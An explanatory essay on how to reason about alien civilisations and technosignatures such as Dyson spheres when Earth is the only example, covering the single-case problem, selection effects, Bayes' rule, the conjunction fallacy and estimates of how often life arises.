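# Predicting what alien civilisations would do when Earth is the only known example

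## The task and the single example it rests on

Earth is the only planet known to have life, and only one species there has built a technological civilisation. Scientists and philosophers still try to predict what problems other civilisations would face, how they would solve them, and what signs of their technology (technosignatures) a telescope might detect. Astronomers use these predictions to choose what to search for. A search that finds nothing counts as evidence only if there was good reason to expect a sign.

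Most of the predictions take the same form: every civilisation meets problem X, a capable one solves it by Y, so astronomers should see Z. In the best-known example, the problem is a shortage of energy. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a species whose energy supply kept growing could end up surrounding its star with collectors, whose waste heat would glow in the infrared. A swarm or shell of collectors that captures much of a star's light is now called a Dyson sphere. Dyson had in mind a loose swarm of separately orbiting objects, as Wright (2020) recounts in *Dyson Spheres*, and he warned that an infrared excess around a star would not by itself show that anyone had built anything.

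According to *Imagining the Alien* (2026), searches for radio messages depend on a similar series of assumptions: that aliens exist, that they want to announce themselves, that they do so with the technology Earth had in the mid-twentieth century, and that humans could understand their messages. The paper's author thinks this very unlikely but still supports the searches.

Some steps of such a prediction can be supported better than others. In the Dyson case, the step from enclosing a star to giving off waste heat is physics. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that thermodynamics forces the builders, whatever they intend, to shed a large part of the energy they use as waste heat. But the claims that civilisations run short of energy and respond by enclosing their star rest on a sample of one, Earth, where humanity has hardly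 begun to enclose the Sun. By the estimate in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), it has put very roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit, enough to block about 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's escaping light (one part in ten billion billion).

### What one case can and cannot show

The single example of Earth is enough to show that life can arise from non-living matter and that a species can come to build radio transmitters and spacecraft. No Dyson sphere is known to exist, so only engineering arguments support the idea that one could be built.

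The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained in an essay for Time why one case does not show how often life arises. People would find life on Earth whether every suitable planet produces it or only Earth ever did. Gould allowed that life's early appearance in the fossil record hints that it starts easily, but wrote that "good luck in one try proves nothing", since a person may win the lottery with a first ticket.

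A single case cannot show how much cases vary. The standard estimate of variance divides the sum of the squared distances from the average by one less than the number of cases. For a single case, that gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The philosopher Carol Cleland illustrates the problem with a scientist who has to work out the essential features of mammals from zebras alone. The scientist might conclude that all mammals have hooves and stripes, and might dismiss mammary glands because only half of zebras have them.

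Even so, people can sometimes justifiably generalise from one case. A chemist who finds that one pure sample of a new metal conducts electricity can expect every other sample to conduct it, because chemists already know that samples of an element resemble one another in such respects. A traveller who meets one left-handed islander learns very little about how many islanders are left-handed, since people are known to differ in handedness. No one has observed a range of civilisations and learned which of their traits vary, so a forecaster has to get that background knowledge some other way.

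In his chapter of Dick's *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015), the philosopher Carlos Mariscal proposes judging whether a feature of life on Earth would occur elsewhere by asking why Earth has it. He argues that a claim applies only as widely as the least general fact in its justification. For example, all organisms use the same genetic code, the table by which 64 three-letter sequences specify 20 amino acids. Francis Crick's explanation was that all life on Earth inherited the code from common ancestors, in whom any change would have been mostly lethal. A different start could have fixed a different code, so nobody should expect this one elsewhere. Mariscal contrasts this with the generalisation that heredity is digital. If someone photocopies a poem, then photocopies the copy, and so on, the page ends up illegible, because each round adds specks and nothing removes them.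 Any organisms that must copy themselves faithfully without limit would face the same problem and would need some lossless code. Because that explanation doesn't depend on Earth's history, Mariscal expects heredity to be digital wherever life evolves.

This is the most useful rule available for a sample of one, but it assumes that the explanation is correct, and an explanation devised to fit one case has not yet been checked against a second. Mariscal accepts that some claims that pass his test will turn out to be wrong, as some do in every science.

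A single history can also contain repetitions. Earth has gone through several mass extinctions, and Mariscal notes that diversity rose again shortly after each. Human societies similarly provide many examples of how motives vary. In *The social science perspective on the Fermi paradox*, Shkurko (2024) argues that the one civilisation we can study is informative, and that its clearest lesson is that people differ widely in their goals and act differently even when they share them. He therefore objects to explanations that attribute one human motive, such as fear of attracting attention, to every alien species at every time. These repetitions are weaker evidence than separate cases would be, because all the species share an ancestry and all the societies are human.

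### Two opposite reactions

Some writers conclude that we can infer nothing about life elsewhere from Earth. Philosophers of biology call the difficulty of generalising from one example the "N = 1 problem", and Cleland (2019), in *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life*, holds that one cannot safely generalise from a single example to all life. Gould advised finding a second, independent example of life, in the laboratory or on another world.

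The doubt is much older than astrobiology. In David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779; reproduced at Hume Texts Online), the sceptic Philo asks whether we have any reasonable ground to think that the inhabitants of other planets have anything like human reason. He says an argument from experience needs two kinds of thing that people have always observed together, and he cannot see how it applies to objects that are "single, individual, without parallel". His opponent replies that the same objection would rule out Copernican astronomy, since nobody has seen other earths move. Philo answers that the Moon, Venus and the other planets are other earths. Galileo had to show, feature by feature, that the Moon resembles the Earth before astronomers could apply conclusions about one to the other.

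Philo's reply shows where the sceptics are right and where they go too far. Astronomers can compare many stars and planets, and we can confirm the physics of waste heat without finding a second civilisation. But we have no other civilisations to compare with ours yet, so the sceptics' objection still applies to questions about how often civilisations arise and what they want.

Other writers rely on the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that Earth is a typical member of some class of planets or civilisations. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) gives the reasoning that, without further information, we are more likely to find ourselves in a common situation than in a rare one. Many authors equate the principle of mediocrity with the Copernican principle, which strictly holds only that the universe looks the same on average from any position.

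The presumption can yield strong conclusions. *The Copernican Principle Rules Out BLC1 as a Technological Radio Signal* (2021) uses it to dismiss a candidate radio signal from the nearest star system. In 2020 Tom Westby and Christopher Conselice used it to estimate that our galaxy holds about 36 communicating civilisations, with a range from about six to over 200. The strong version of their assumption is that intelligent life appears 4.5 to 5.5 billion years after its planet forms, as it seems to have done on Earth. The astrophysicist Caleb Scharf objected in *The Trouble with Counting Alien Civilizations* (Nautilus, 2020) that intelligent beings who had appeared much earlier or later would pick their own date as the likely one.

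Balbi and Lingam (2023) point out in *Beyond Mediocrity* that whether Earth is typical depends on whether it is treated as a random draw from all planets, from habitable planets or from planets with observers. The Sun is not a typical star, since the smaller and longer-lived M-dwarfs far outnumber stars of its type. Saying that Earth is typical of Earth-like planets is safe but uninformative. The principle holds only when the draw is random and the forecaster can say what it is drawn from. The draw is then more likely to be of a common kind than a rare one, and even a single draw shifts the odds by an amount that can be calculated with probability theory.

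### Four tools

Suppose a commuter keeps a record for 100 days.

| | Bus late | Bus on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Dry | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| All days | 27 | 73 | 100 |

**Conditional probability** is the probability of a claim, assuming that other stated claims are true. The bus was late on 20 of the 30 rainy days, so the probability of a late bus given rain is 20/30, or about 0.67, compared with 0.27 over all days.

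**The product rule** gives the probability that two claims are both true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For rain and a late bus, that is 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.20, which matches the 20 days in the table. Multiplying instead by 0.27, the share of all days with a late bus, would give 0.08, or 8 days rather than 20. With more claims, each new probability is multiplied in the same way and calculated as if all the earlier claims were true. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, illustrate the rule with birthplaces. The share of humanity born in Sydney equals the share born in Australia times the share of Australians born in Sydney. They consider the Drake equation, a formula for the number of detectable civilisations, the most famous use of the rule in astrobiology.

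**Bayes' rule** shows how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. Call the claim H and the evidence E. The probability of H before the evidence is its prior, the probability afterwards is its posterior, and the probability of E if H is true is the likelihood. The rule states that

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

The same formula holds for "not H". Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves a version in odds, where odds are the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it:

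posterior odds = prior odds × P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

Suppose the commuter is indoors with the blinds down and hears that the bus is late. The prior odds of rain are 30 to 70. A late bus has probability 0.67 in rain and 0.10 in dry weather, so the news multiplies the odds by about 6.7. The posterior odds are 20 to 7, a probability of 0.74. This matches the table, in which 20 of the 27 late days were wet.

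Brewer and colleagues apply the rule to a sample of one. In their example, Alice has spent her life in a cell. She knows that she was born in Wales and that Wales and the United States exist, but she knows nothing about the size of their populations. She first treats every possible Welsh share of the combined population, from none to all, as equally probable, so the odds that Wales has more people are 1 to 1. If Wales has more people, its average share is 3/4, so the probability of being born there is 3/4. If it has fewer, the probability is 1/4. Her birth in Wales therefore multiplies the odds by 3, and she should now give a probability of 3/4 to Wales having more people than the United States.

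Alice's arithmetic is correct, but her conclusion is badly wrong, since the United States has around a hundred times as many people as Wales. Brewer and colleagues point out that a person born in Monaco could reason in the same way. The method does not guarantee that every observer's evidence will point towards the truth. Alice's 3/4 also depends heavily on her starting odds. If she had started with odds of 1 to 1,000 for Wales, the same factor of 3 would have left her at 3 to 1,000. Scientific American's *Life's Probability Problem* similarly says that, with one data point, the limits on estimates of life's frequency mostly reflect the assumptions that went into the calculation.

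**A selection effect** is a distortion that arises because only some cases could have been observed. A pollster who phones people will find that everyone who answers owns a telephone, however rare telephones are. Balbi and Lingam use an urn of red and white balls. For example, one hypothesis might be that 90 of 100 balls are white, and another that only 1 is. If a ball drawn at random is white, the likelihoods are 0.90 and 0.01, so the draw multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly white urn by 90.

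If you are instead asleep while somebody draws balls, and they wake you only when a white one comes up, you are certain to wake to a white ball under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. You learn only that the urn holds at least one white ball. People who find life on their own planet are in the same position, because they could not have arisen on a planet without it.

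Selection cancels evidence only if every observer would have had it. If observers can also live around M-dwarfs, not all of them would orbit a Sun-like star as we do. Brewer and colleagues conclude that our orbiting one counts somewhat against the hypothesis that M-dwarfs host the great majority of life. For predictions about technology, it is harder to tell which evidence every observer would have. Any species that wonders about alien civilisations in the way astronomers do must already have telescopes and the industry to make them. If reaching that point requires growing energy use, the growth seen on Earth is weaker evidence about civilisations in general than it appears.

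### The order of work

A forecaster starts by splitting a prediction into the claims that must all be true for it to hold. The prediction that aliens build Dyson spheres, for example, requires at least that other civilisations exist, that their demand for energy keeps growing, and that they meet it by enclosing a star. Writing the claims out guards against the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone.

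Next, the forecaster finds what supports each link and asks, following Mariscal, whether that support comes from physics, from evolution, or from something that merely happened on Earth. The forecaster then gives each link a probability conditional on the links before it and multiplies them. The product will be too high if the forecaster has left out a link, and too low if the conditional probabilities are too small, as in the commuter's estimate of 8 days instead of 20, so it needs checking for both errors.

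The last step is to compare the prediction with observations. If astronomers search many stars for infrared waste heat and find no Dyson sphere, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much less probable the prediction becomes. The change depends on how likely the search was to find nothing if the prediction were true.

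## Writing the prediction out as separate claims

Adding a detail to a prediction cannot make it more probable, because the product rule multiplies its probability by a number no greater than 1. "A civilisation runs short of energy and surrounds its star with collectors" is therefore at most as probable as "a civilisation runs short of energy". If a prediction needs six claims, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole prediction has about a 53% chance.

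The same details often make a prediction more convincing. The claim that some civilisation has enclosed its star sounds arbitrary on its own, but almost inevitable at the end of a story in which growing demand exhausts a planet's resources and its inhabitants turn to their sun. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly with questions unrelated to aliens.

### Linda and the invasion of Poland

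In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 students a description of an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. They had committed the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first.

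Tversky and Kahneman thought people make this error because they judge how well Linda matches the type of person that each statement brings to mind, and adding "feminist" improves the match. They called this representativeness. They asked another group to rank eight statements about Linda by how much she resembles a typical member of the group that each one describes. The average ranking by resemblance had a correlation of 0.98 with the average ranking by probability. When they dropped the description and called Linda only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

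They then tried to make the rule more obvious. Having people rate each statement from 1 to 9 barely helped, since 82% still rated the conjunction higher. Spelling out in the shorter statement that Linda works as a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist lowered the figure to 57%, and asking which statement people would bet $10 on lowered it to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale. Training helped only when the two statements were easy to compare. When they were scattered among six others, doctoral students in decision science broke the rule about as often as beginners did.

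Predictions about aliens usually join a cause to an effect, and Tversky and Kahneman tested predictions of this kind too. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

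Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, but the professionals as a group gave the narrower event more than three times the probability of the broader one. Students made a similar error when they estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California that causes such a flood.

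Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are. A break in relations is quite likely if Soviet troops enter Poland, and that higher probability raises people's estimate that both will happen. The Dyson sphere prediction has the same structure. A reader will probably answer yes to "Would a civilisation that was desperate for energy collect starlight?" and can easily transfer that yes to the whole prediction, including the assumption of desperation.

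Detail can also be convincing for a better reason. *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks*, a paper on reasoning in autism, draws on an analysis by the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji in which evidence can support a conjunction more strongly than one of its parts. Suppose that 1% of all women are bank tellers and 0.2% are feminist bank tellers, but that among women who fit Linda's description the figures are 0.5% and 0.4%. The description then halves the probability that Linda is a bank teller and doubles the probability that she is a feminist bank teller. Someone who says the description favours the conjunction more is right, even though the conjunction is still less probable than her being a bank teller.

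### What people mean by "probable"

The main objection to these experiments is that the participants may have answered a different question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" in everyday language can mean plausible, credible or supported by evidence. People normally assume that a speaker has a reason for telling them something. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda is irrelevant to the correct answer, so a cooperative listener looks for a meaning that makes the description relevant.

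To check this, they gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the rule. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability" in the problem to an imaginary participant who spoke little German. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". In another study, 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers, feminists, or both, and none broke the rule. Across the experiments that Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed, the median rate of violations was 87% when people ranked probabilities and 17% when they estimated frequencies. They attributed part of that gap to the difference between ranking and estimating.

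Tversky and Kahneman had already found that frequencies help. In a question about heart attacks among men in a health survey, 65% of students broke the rule when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men were affected. Tversky and Kahneman did not accept that the error was only a matter of wording. In one test they avoided the word "probability" and asked students to bet on which sequence of colours would appear in repeated rolls of a die with four green and two red faces. Green-red-green-red-red-red contains red-green-red-red-red, so it cannot come up more often. With $25 at stake, 65% of 125 students still chose the longer sequence, whose share of greens is closer to the die's. Hertwig and Gigerenzer answer that students may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds in any order, which would make the longer sequence the better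 bet.

The answers from the forecasters in Istanbul are harder to explain this way. They chose from a scale of percentages running from less than 0.01% to 50% or more, so they are unlikely to have thought they were judging plausibility.

Kahneman and Hertwig later tested their disagreement together in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Separate groups of participants each estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit one description. Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to include people who are only one of the two, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists" to rule that out. In two of the three experiments, participants also judged unrelated "filler" groups, such as high school teachers.

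Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test without fillers on 1,032 people, having registered their plan in advance. These are the average estimates per 100 people like Linda:

| Test | Fillers | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
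|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 1 | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 2 | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, experiment 3 | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 0 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's wording removed the effect in experiment 2, but the larger replication, which also had no fillers, found the effect with both wordings, so an ambiguous "and" looks like a poor explanation. The effect also depends on the story. Both teams used a sketch of James, the rebellious son of bohemian parents, and asked how many people like him are Republicans, or both Republicans and artists. In the replication, the estimate for Republicans who are also artists was slightly lower than for Republicans alone. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that James was less like a typical artist than Linda was like a typical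 feminist.

The results depended on whether people saw the descriptions together. Students who estimated the numbers of bank tellers, feminists and feminist bank tellers side by side seldom broke the rule. When each person saw only one description, those who saw the detailed one gave higher estimates, even when asked for frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people outside the laboratory also usually judge a claim alone, because nobody supplies the shorter claim for comparison. Similarly, someone who reads that aliens will build Dyson spheres because they need energy is not shown the shorter claim that aliens will build Dyson spheres.

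Payment and discussion reduce the conjunction fallacy but don't eliminate it. In *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), Yechiam and Zeif combined studies with 3,276 participants and found that people answered correctly 45% of the time without a reward for the right answer and 55% of the time with one. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (2010), Charness, Karni and Levin repeated the Linda question with and without small payments. They found that the error became much less common when people could consult each other, especially in threes, and they doubt that it matters much for real economic decisions.

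But people also break the conjunction rule when they forecast real events. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) describes a study in which 1,451 Americans judged how likely each candidate was to win particular states and pairs of states shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Their answers reliably broke the rule, although the questions contained no personality sketch.

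A forecaster could obey the conjunction rule by putting the conjunction just below its least probable part and still be far too high. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* notes that most experiments on the rule ask people which of two claims is more probable and never ask for the probability of both together. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier studies in which people generally gave conjunctions higher probabilities than the product rule gives.

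In their heart-attack question, asking students first for the share of men over 55 cut the error rate from 65% to 31%, and also asking for numbers of men cut it to 11%. A forecaster can do the same by imagining 1,000 civilisations and writing down how many satisfy the first claim, how many of those also satisfy the second, and so on, so that the count can never rise from one claim to the next.

### 'Oumuamua and the light sail

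The astronomer Ćirković (2022), in *Alien technology, conjunction and ergodicity*, thinks that people who search for alien technology commit the conjunction fallacy or come very close to it. His example is 'Oumuamua, an interstellar object that passed through the Solar System in 2017 and that the astrophysicist Avi Loeb proposed was an alien light sail, a thin sheet pushed along by the pressure of light. Ćirković imagines giving people a fair description of the object and of the arguments on both sides, and then asking which is more probable:

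1. 'Oumuamua is an extraterrestrial artefact.
2. 'Oumuamua is an extraterrestrial artefact and it is a solar sail.

A light sail is also called a solar sail. The first statement also covers a probe, a fragment of a wrecked ship and any device that nobody on Earth has thought of, so it must be at least as probable as the second.

Ćirković emailed the question to about a dozen astrobiologists he knew, and writes that they did even worse than the people who answered the Linda problem. He calls the poll completely unofficial and gives no counts. If there were twelve replies, doing worse than the 85% error rate on the Linda problem would mean at least eleven wrong answers. Even if the astrobiologists had been a random sample, eleven out of twelve would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 62% to almost 100%. Some of them may also have read the first statement as "an artefact,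 but not a sail". Tversky and Kahneman used their rating scale to test for that kind of reading in the Linda problem, but Ćirković reports no such check. The poll shows that several specialists chose the conjunction, but not whether astrobiologists make the error more often than other people, or why.

His remarks on where the detail comes from are more useful. Nobody has seen an alien artefact, so nobody can know what a typical one is like. Ćirković notes that Loeb admitted to having been influenced by his work with the Breakthrough Initiative, which promotes sails for interstellar travel, and that popular culture tends to show alien technology as human technology slightly improved. A sail seems a fitting detail because humans are planning to build sails, which says little about what other civilisations build. (He also argues that older civilisations would have replaced sails with something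 better.)

Loeb's attention to the more specific claim is reasonable in itself. Physicists can calculate from "it is a sail" how sunlight should push the object, but they can predict very little from "it is an artefact". Tversky and Kahneman similarly note that an inflation forecast of 6% to 9% may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to prove right. A good hypothesis has to be specific enough to test, but the fallacy is to treat the extra detail as a reason to believe it.

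### Six links

Written out in this way, the Dyson sphere prediction becomes a chain of six links, each of which supposes that the earlier ones are true:

1. Another technological civilisation arises in the Galaxy.
2. It lasts long enough for very large engineering.
3. Its energy use outgrows its planet.
4. It turns to starlight and not to another source.
5. It captures enough starlight to be noticed.
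6. The structure stands at the time we observe.

Most people who describe the prediction mention links 3 and 4 and take the rest for granted. Link 4 makes the prediction more specific, as the sail does in the 'Oumuamua question. A civilisation that finds more energy might get it from nuclear fusion or from sources we have not discovered, rather than by collecting starlight.

Ćirković expects that building a Dyson sphere would take thousands of years at best, so link 2 must cover at least that long. He thinks a finished sphere could last for millions if not billions of years without maintenance, and compares it to the Pyramids, which have outlived their builders' civilisation. If so, link 6 could hold even if the builders died out soon after finishing. The comparison suits a single massive structure better than the loose swarm Dyson had in mind, since the members of an abandoned swarm might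 drift and collide. Link 6 also requires the structure to have been standing when the light we receive left it, which for the far side of the Galaxy was tens of thousands of years ago.

Link 5 is vague until the forecaster says how much light is enough and for which telescope. A demanding threshold makes the link less probable, but it also makes a failure to find anything more informative, because a survey would be less likely to miss such a structure. Ćirković argues that a Dyson sphere is detectable from all over the Galaxy with present or slightly better instruments, while a light sail is detectable only from the planetary system it visits. He estimates that this and the sphere's longer life favour the sphere by a factor of between a million and a trillion. That advantage applies to links 5 and 6 and does not make links 2, 3 and 4 more probable.

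The chain describes only one way for a Dyson sphere to come about. A species might build one for reasons unrelated to any shortage, even though link 3 would then be false. The claim "a Dyson sphere stands somewhere in the Galaxy" is therefore at least as probable as the six links together, and a forecaster has to decide which of the two to forecast. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who judge probabilities by telling stories tend to favour one sequence of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways.

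### Some, typical and all

"Civilisations surround their stars with collectors" could mean that some civilisations do so, that a typical one does, or that all of them do. These claims can have very different probabilities. Let M be the number of other civilisations that ever arise in the Galaxy, and let p be the probability that a given one satisfies links 2 to 6. Suppose for now that p is the same for each and that they act independently of one another.

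A given civilisation fails to satisfy the links with probability 1 − p, so all M of them fail with probability (1 − p)^M. The probability that at least one succeeds is what remains:

P(some) = 1 − (1 − p)^M

The probability that every one of them succeeds is

P(all) = p^M

The claim that a typical civilisation builds a Dyson sphere means that p is more than one half. This claim doesn't depend on M, and it is the relevant one for a forecast about one particular civilisation, such as the nearest.

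As the number of civilisations grows, one of the other two claims becomes more likely and the other less likely. The table compares a rare habit, which each civilisation has a 1% chance of adopting, with a nearly universal one, which each has a 99% chance of adopting.

| Number of civilisations (M) | At least one adopts the 1% habit | All adopt the 99% habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
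| 100 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.00004 |

Each row adds up to 1 because either every civilisation has a given habit or at least one lacks it. If each of 1,000 independent civilisations has a 99% chance of having the habit, at least one will almost certainly lack it.

A search for technosignatures needs only a claim about some civilisations. Predictions usually take the form "every civilisation meets problem X and solves it by Y", which is a far broader claim than the search needs. Claims about all civilisations matter for explaining why astronomers have found no sign of anyone. If the explanation is that civilisations hide, a single one that does not hide could be enough to undermine it. Shkurko's objection to giving every alien species the same human motive is strong for this reason.

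Even if some civilisations last, some outgrow their planets and some collect starlight, there may be none that does all three. Similarly, some people live to be 100 and some run a marathon in under three hours, but it doesn't follow that anybody does both. The forecaster therefore has to multiply the probabilities of the links for a single civilisation to get p, and only then bring in M.

M must also count the civilisations that the links apply to. Westby and Conselice's figure of about 36 covers only civilisations that are communicating now. If a Dyson sphere can outlast its builders, M should include civilisations that have died out, and could be much larger.

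Both formulas can give badly wrong answers if the civilisations are not independent or if the forecaster is unsure of p. Suppose there is a 50% chance that enclosing a star is impossible for some reason that applies everywhere, making p 0, and a 50% chance that p is 0.02. Putting the average, 0.01, into the formula with 1,000 civilisations gives a probability of 0.99996 that at least one builds a Dyson sphere. The correct answer is about 0.5, because the obstacle, if it exists, stops all 1,000. The forecaster should work out the formula for each possible value of p and average the results.

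A shared cause can likewise keep a claim about all civilisations plausible. If there is a 50% chance that something forces every civilisation to adopt a habit, the probability that all of them adopt it is at least 0.5, however many there are. Thermodynamics is such a cause for waste heat. Any civilisation that uses a star's energy must give off heat, so p is 1, and p^M is 1 for any number of civilisations M.

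## Estimating how common life is from one planet

The first link in the Dyson sphere chain is that another technological civilisation arises in the Galaxy. The probability of this depends on how many planets could support life and on the chance that any one of them produces such a civilisation. Telescopes can help us estimate the number of planets, but the evidence for the chance per planet comes from Earth: we exist, life began early in the planet's history, and intelligence arrived late. All of this evidence is subject to a selection effect.

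### Our own existence

Brewer and colleagues apply the reasoning of their Wales example to this question. Suppose the universe contains N sites, such as habitable planets, where life could begin. Let θ (theta) be the probability that life begins at a given site, and φ (phi) the probability that life, once it has begun, leads to conscious observers. A site then produces observers with probability θφ.

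Alice, the woman in the cell, knows that she exists. Let M be the number of observers in the universe, and ε (epsilon) the tiny chance that any one of them has exactly Alice's memories and circumstances. The probability that Alice exists is then about ε × M. If she thinks of herself as a random draw from all observers, the draw picks her with probability 1/M. The two Ms cancel, which leaves ε however many observers there are. If there are none, the probability is zero. The likelihood is therefore ε times the probability that at least one observer exists anywhere. That probability follows from the formula for "at least one civilisation builds a Dyson sphere", with sites in place of civilisations, and ε is the same under every hypothesis, so

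likelihood ∝ 1 − (1 − θφ)^N

(Here ∝ means "is proportional to".) When N is large, the likelihood depends only on N × θφ, the average number of sites that produce observers.

| Average number of sites with observers | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 |

Our existence raises the odds of a crowded universe, relative to one that averages a single inhabited site, by a factor of only 1/0.63, or about 1.6. Let N be the number of sites and θφ the chance that a given site is inhabited. Our existence is strong evidence only against values of θφ far below 1/N, which would probably have left the universe empty.

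Without the random draw, M no longer cancels, and the likelihood is proportional to N × θφ, so a hypothesis gains support in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. Philosophers call a rule of this kind the self-indication assumption. Brewer and colleagues show that if Alice starts with a log-uniform prior for θ and for φ, which gives every factor of ten the same probability, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that life begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They find it absurd that somebody who has never left a cell could learn this, and they include the draw partly to prevent it. Readers who don't mind the conclusion will find that reason less convincing.

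Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, derive almost the same formula by treating the observable universe as a counting experiment in which humanity is one count. If a universe like ours holds n communicating civilisations on average, the chance that it holds at least one is 1 − e^(−n). They reject any n that makes this chance less than 5%, which leaves n above 0.051. The observable universe has about 2 × 10²² stars and the Galaxy about 3 × 10¹¹, so the equivalent lower limit for the Galaxy is an average of 8 × 10⁻¹³ civilisations. Their n covers only civilisations that are active now, whereas the first link also covers any that have died out.

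They also calculate the chance that somebody else exists, given that we do. The probability of no civilisations is e^(−n), and the probability of exactly one is n × e^(−n). Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability of two or more, and dividing by the probability of at least one gives

P(two or more, given at least one) = (1 − (1 + n)e^(−n)) / (1 − e^(−n))

For n = 1, this probability is 0.264/0.632, or 42%. Baak and Snoek choose n = 1 as a baseline because one observed event suggests an expected number of about one. But n = 0.051 also passes their test and gives 2.5%, while n = 4 gives 92.5%. The 42% therefore depends on assuming n = 1, and our existence doesn't single out that value.

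It is also a figure for the whole observable universe. If n is 1 for the observable universe, it is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the Galaxy, and the chance of a second civilisation in the Galaxy is about the same. An assumption that gives nearly even odds of another civilisation in the observable universe therefore makes the first link almost certainly false.

It is also unclear which sites to count. An observer beyond the observable universe would also find that she exists. If the whole universe is much larger than the observable part, N is much larger too, and our existence is compatible with values of θφ far below the limit of 0.051. Baak and Snoek call the observable universe the most general choice, but the argument from our existence does not require the sites to be visible from Earth.

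### Life's early start

Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago, and proposed dates for the earliest evidence of life range from about 3.5 to 4.2 billion years ago. The brightening Sun will probably end complex life in about a billion years. Since life appeared so early in Earth's habitable period, many people conclude that it begins easily wherever conditions allow.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the early start could be a selection effect. If evolution needs billions of years to produce intelligent beings, they will only find themselves on planets where life began early, however rarely it begins. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) gives an example in which evolution always needs 3.7 billion years to get from the first organisms to us, and the biosphere will collapse in 0.9 billion years. Life then had to begin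 between 4.4 and 2.8 billion years ago. Stromatolites, layered structures that microbes build, show that life existed 3.7 billion years ago, which is unsurprising because it is close to the middle of that range.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, turned the argument into a likelihood. They give the origin of life a constant chance per billion years, λ (lambda), so that life has begun by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Let Δt₁ be the time from when Earth became habitable to the earliest evidence of life. Let Δt₂ be the time from the same moment to the latest date at which life could have begun and still produced us by now. We had to find ourselves on a planet where life began within Δt₂, so the likelihood is the share of those planets on which it began within Δt₁:

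likelihood = (1 − e^(−λΔt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔt₂))

If λ is very large, life begins almost at once everywhere, and the likelihood is 1. If λ is very small, life seldom begins, but where it does, every moment within Δt₂ is equally likely. The likelihood is then Δt₁/Δt₂, however small λ becomes. An early start can therefore favour a high rate over a tiny one by a factor of at most Δt₂/Δt₁.

In the case Spiegel and Turner call optimistic, Δt₁ is 0.2 billion years, Δt₂ is 3 billion years, and the factor is 15. In their conservative cases, Δt₁ is 0.8 billion years, Δt₂ is 0.9 billion years, and the factor is 1.1, which is practically no evidence. The factor reaches 300 only if they assume that life began within 10 million years, and they know of no direct evidence that it did.

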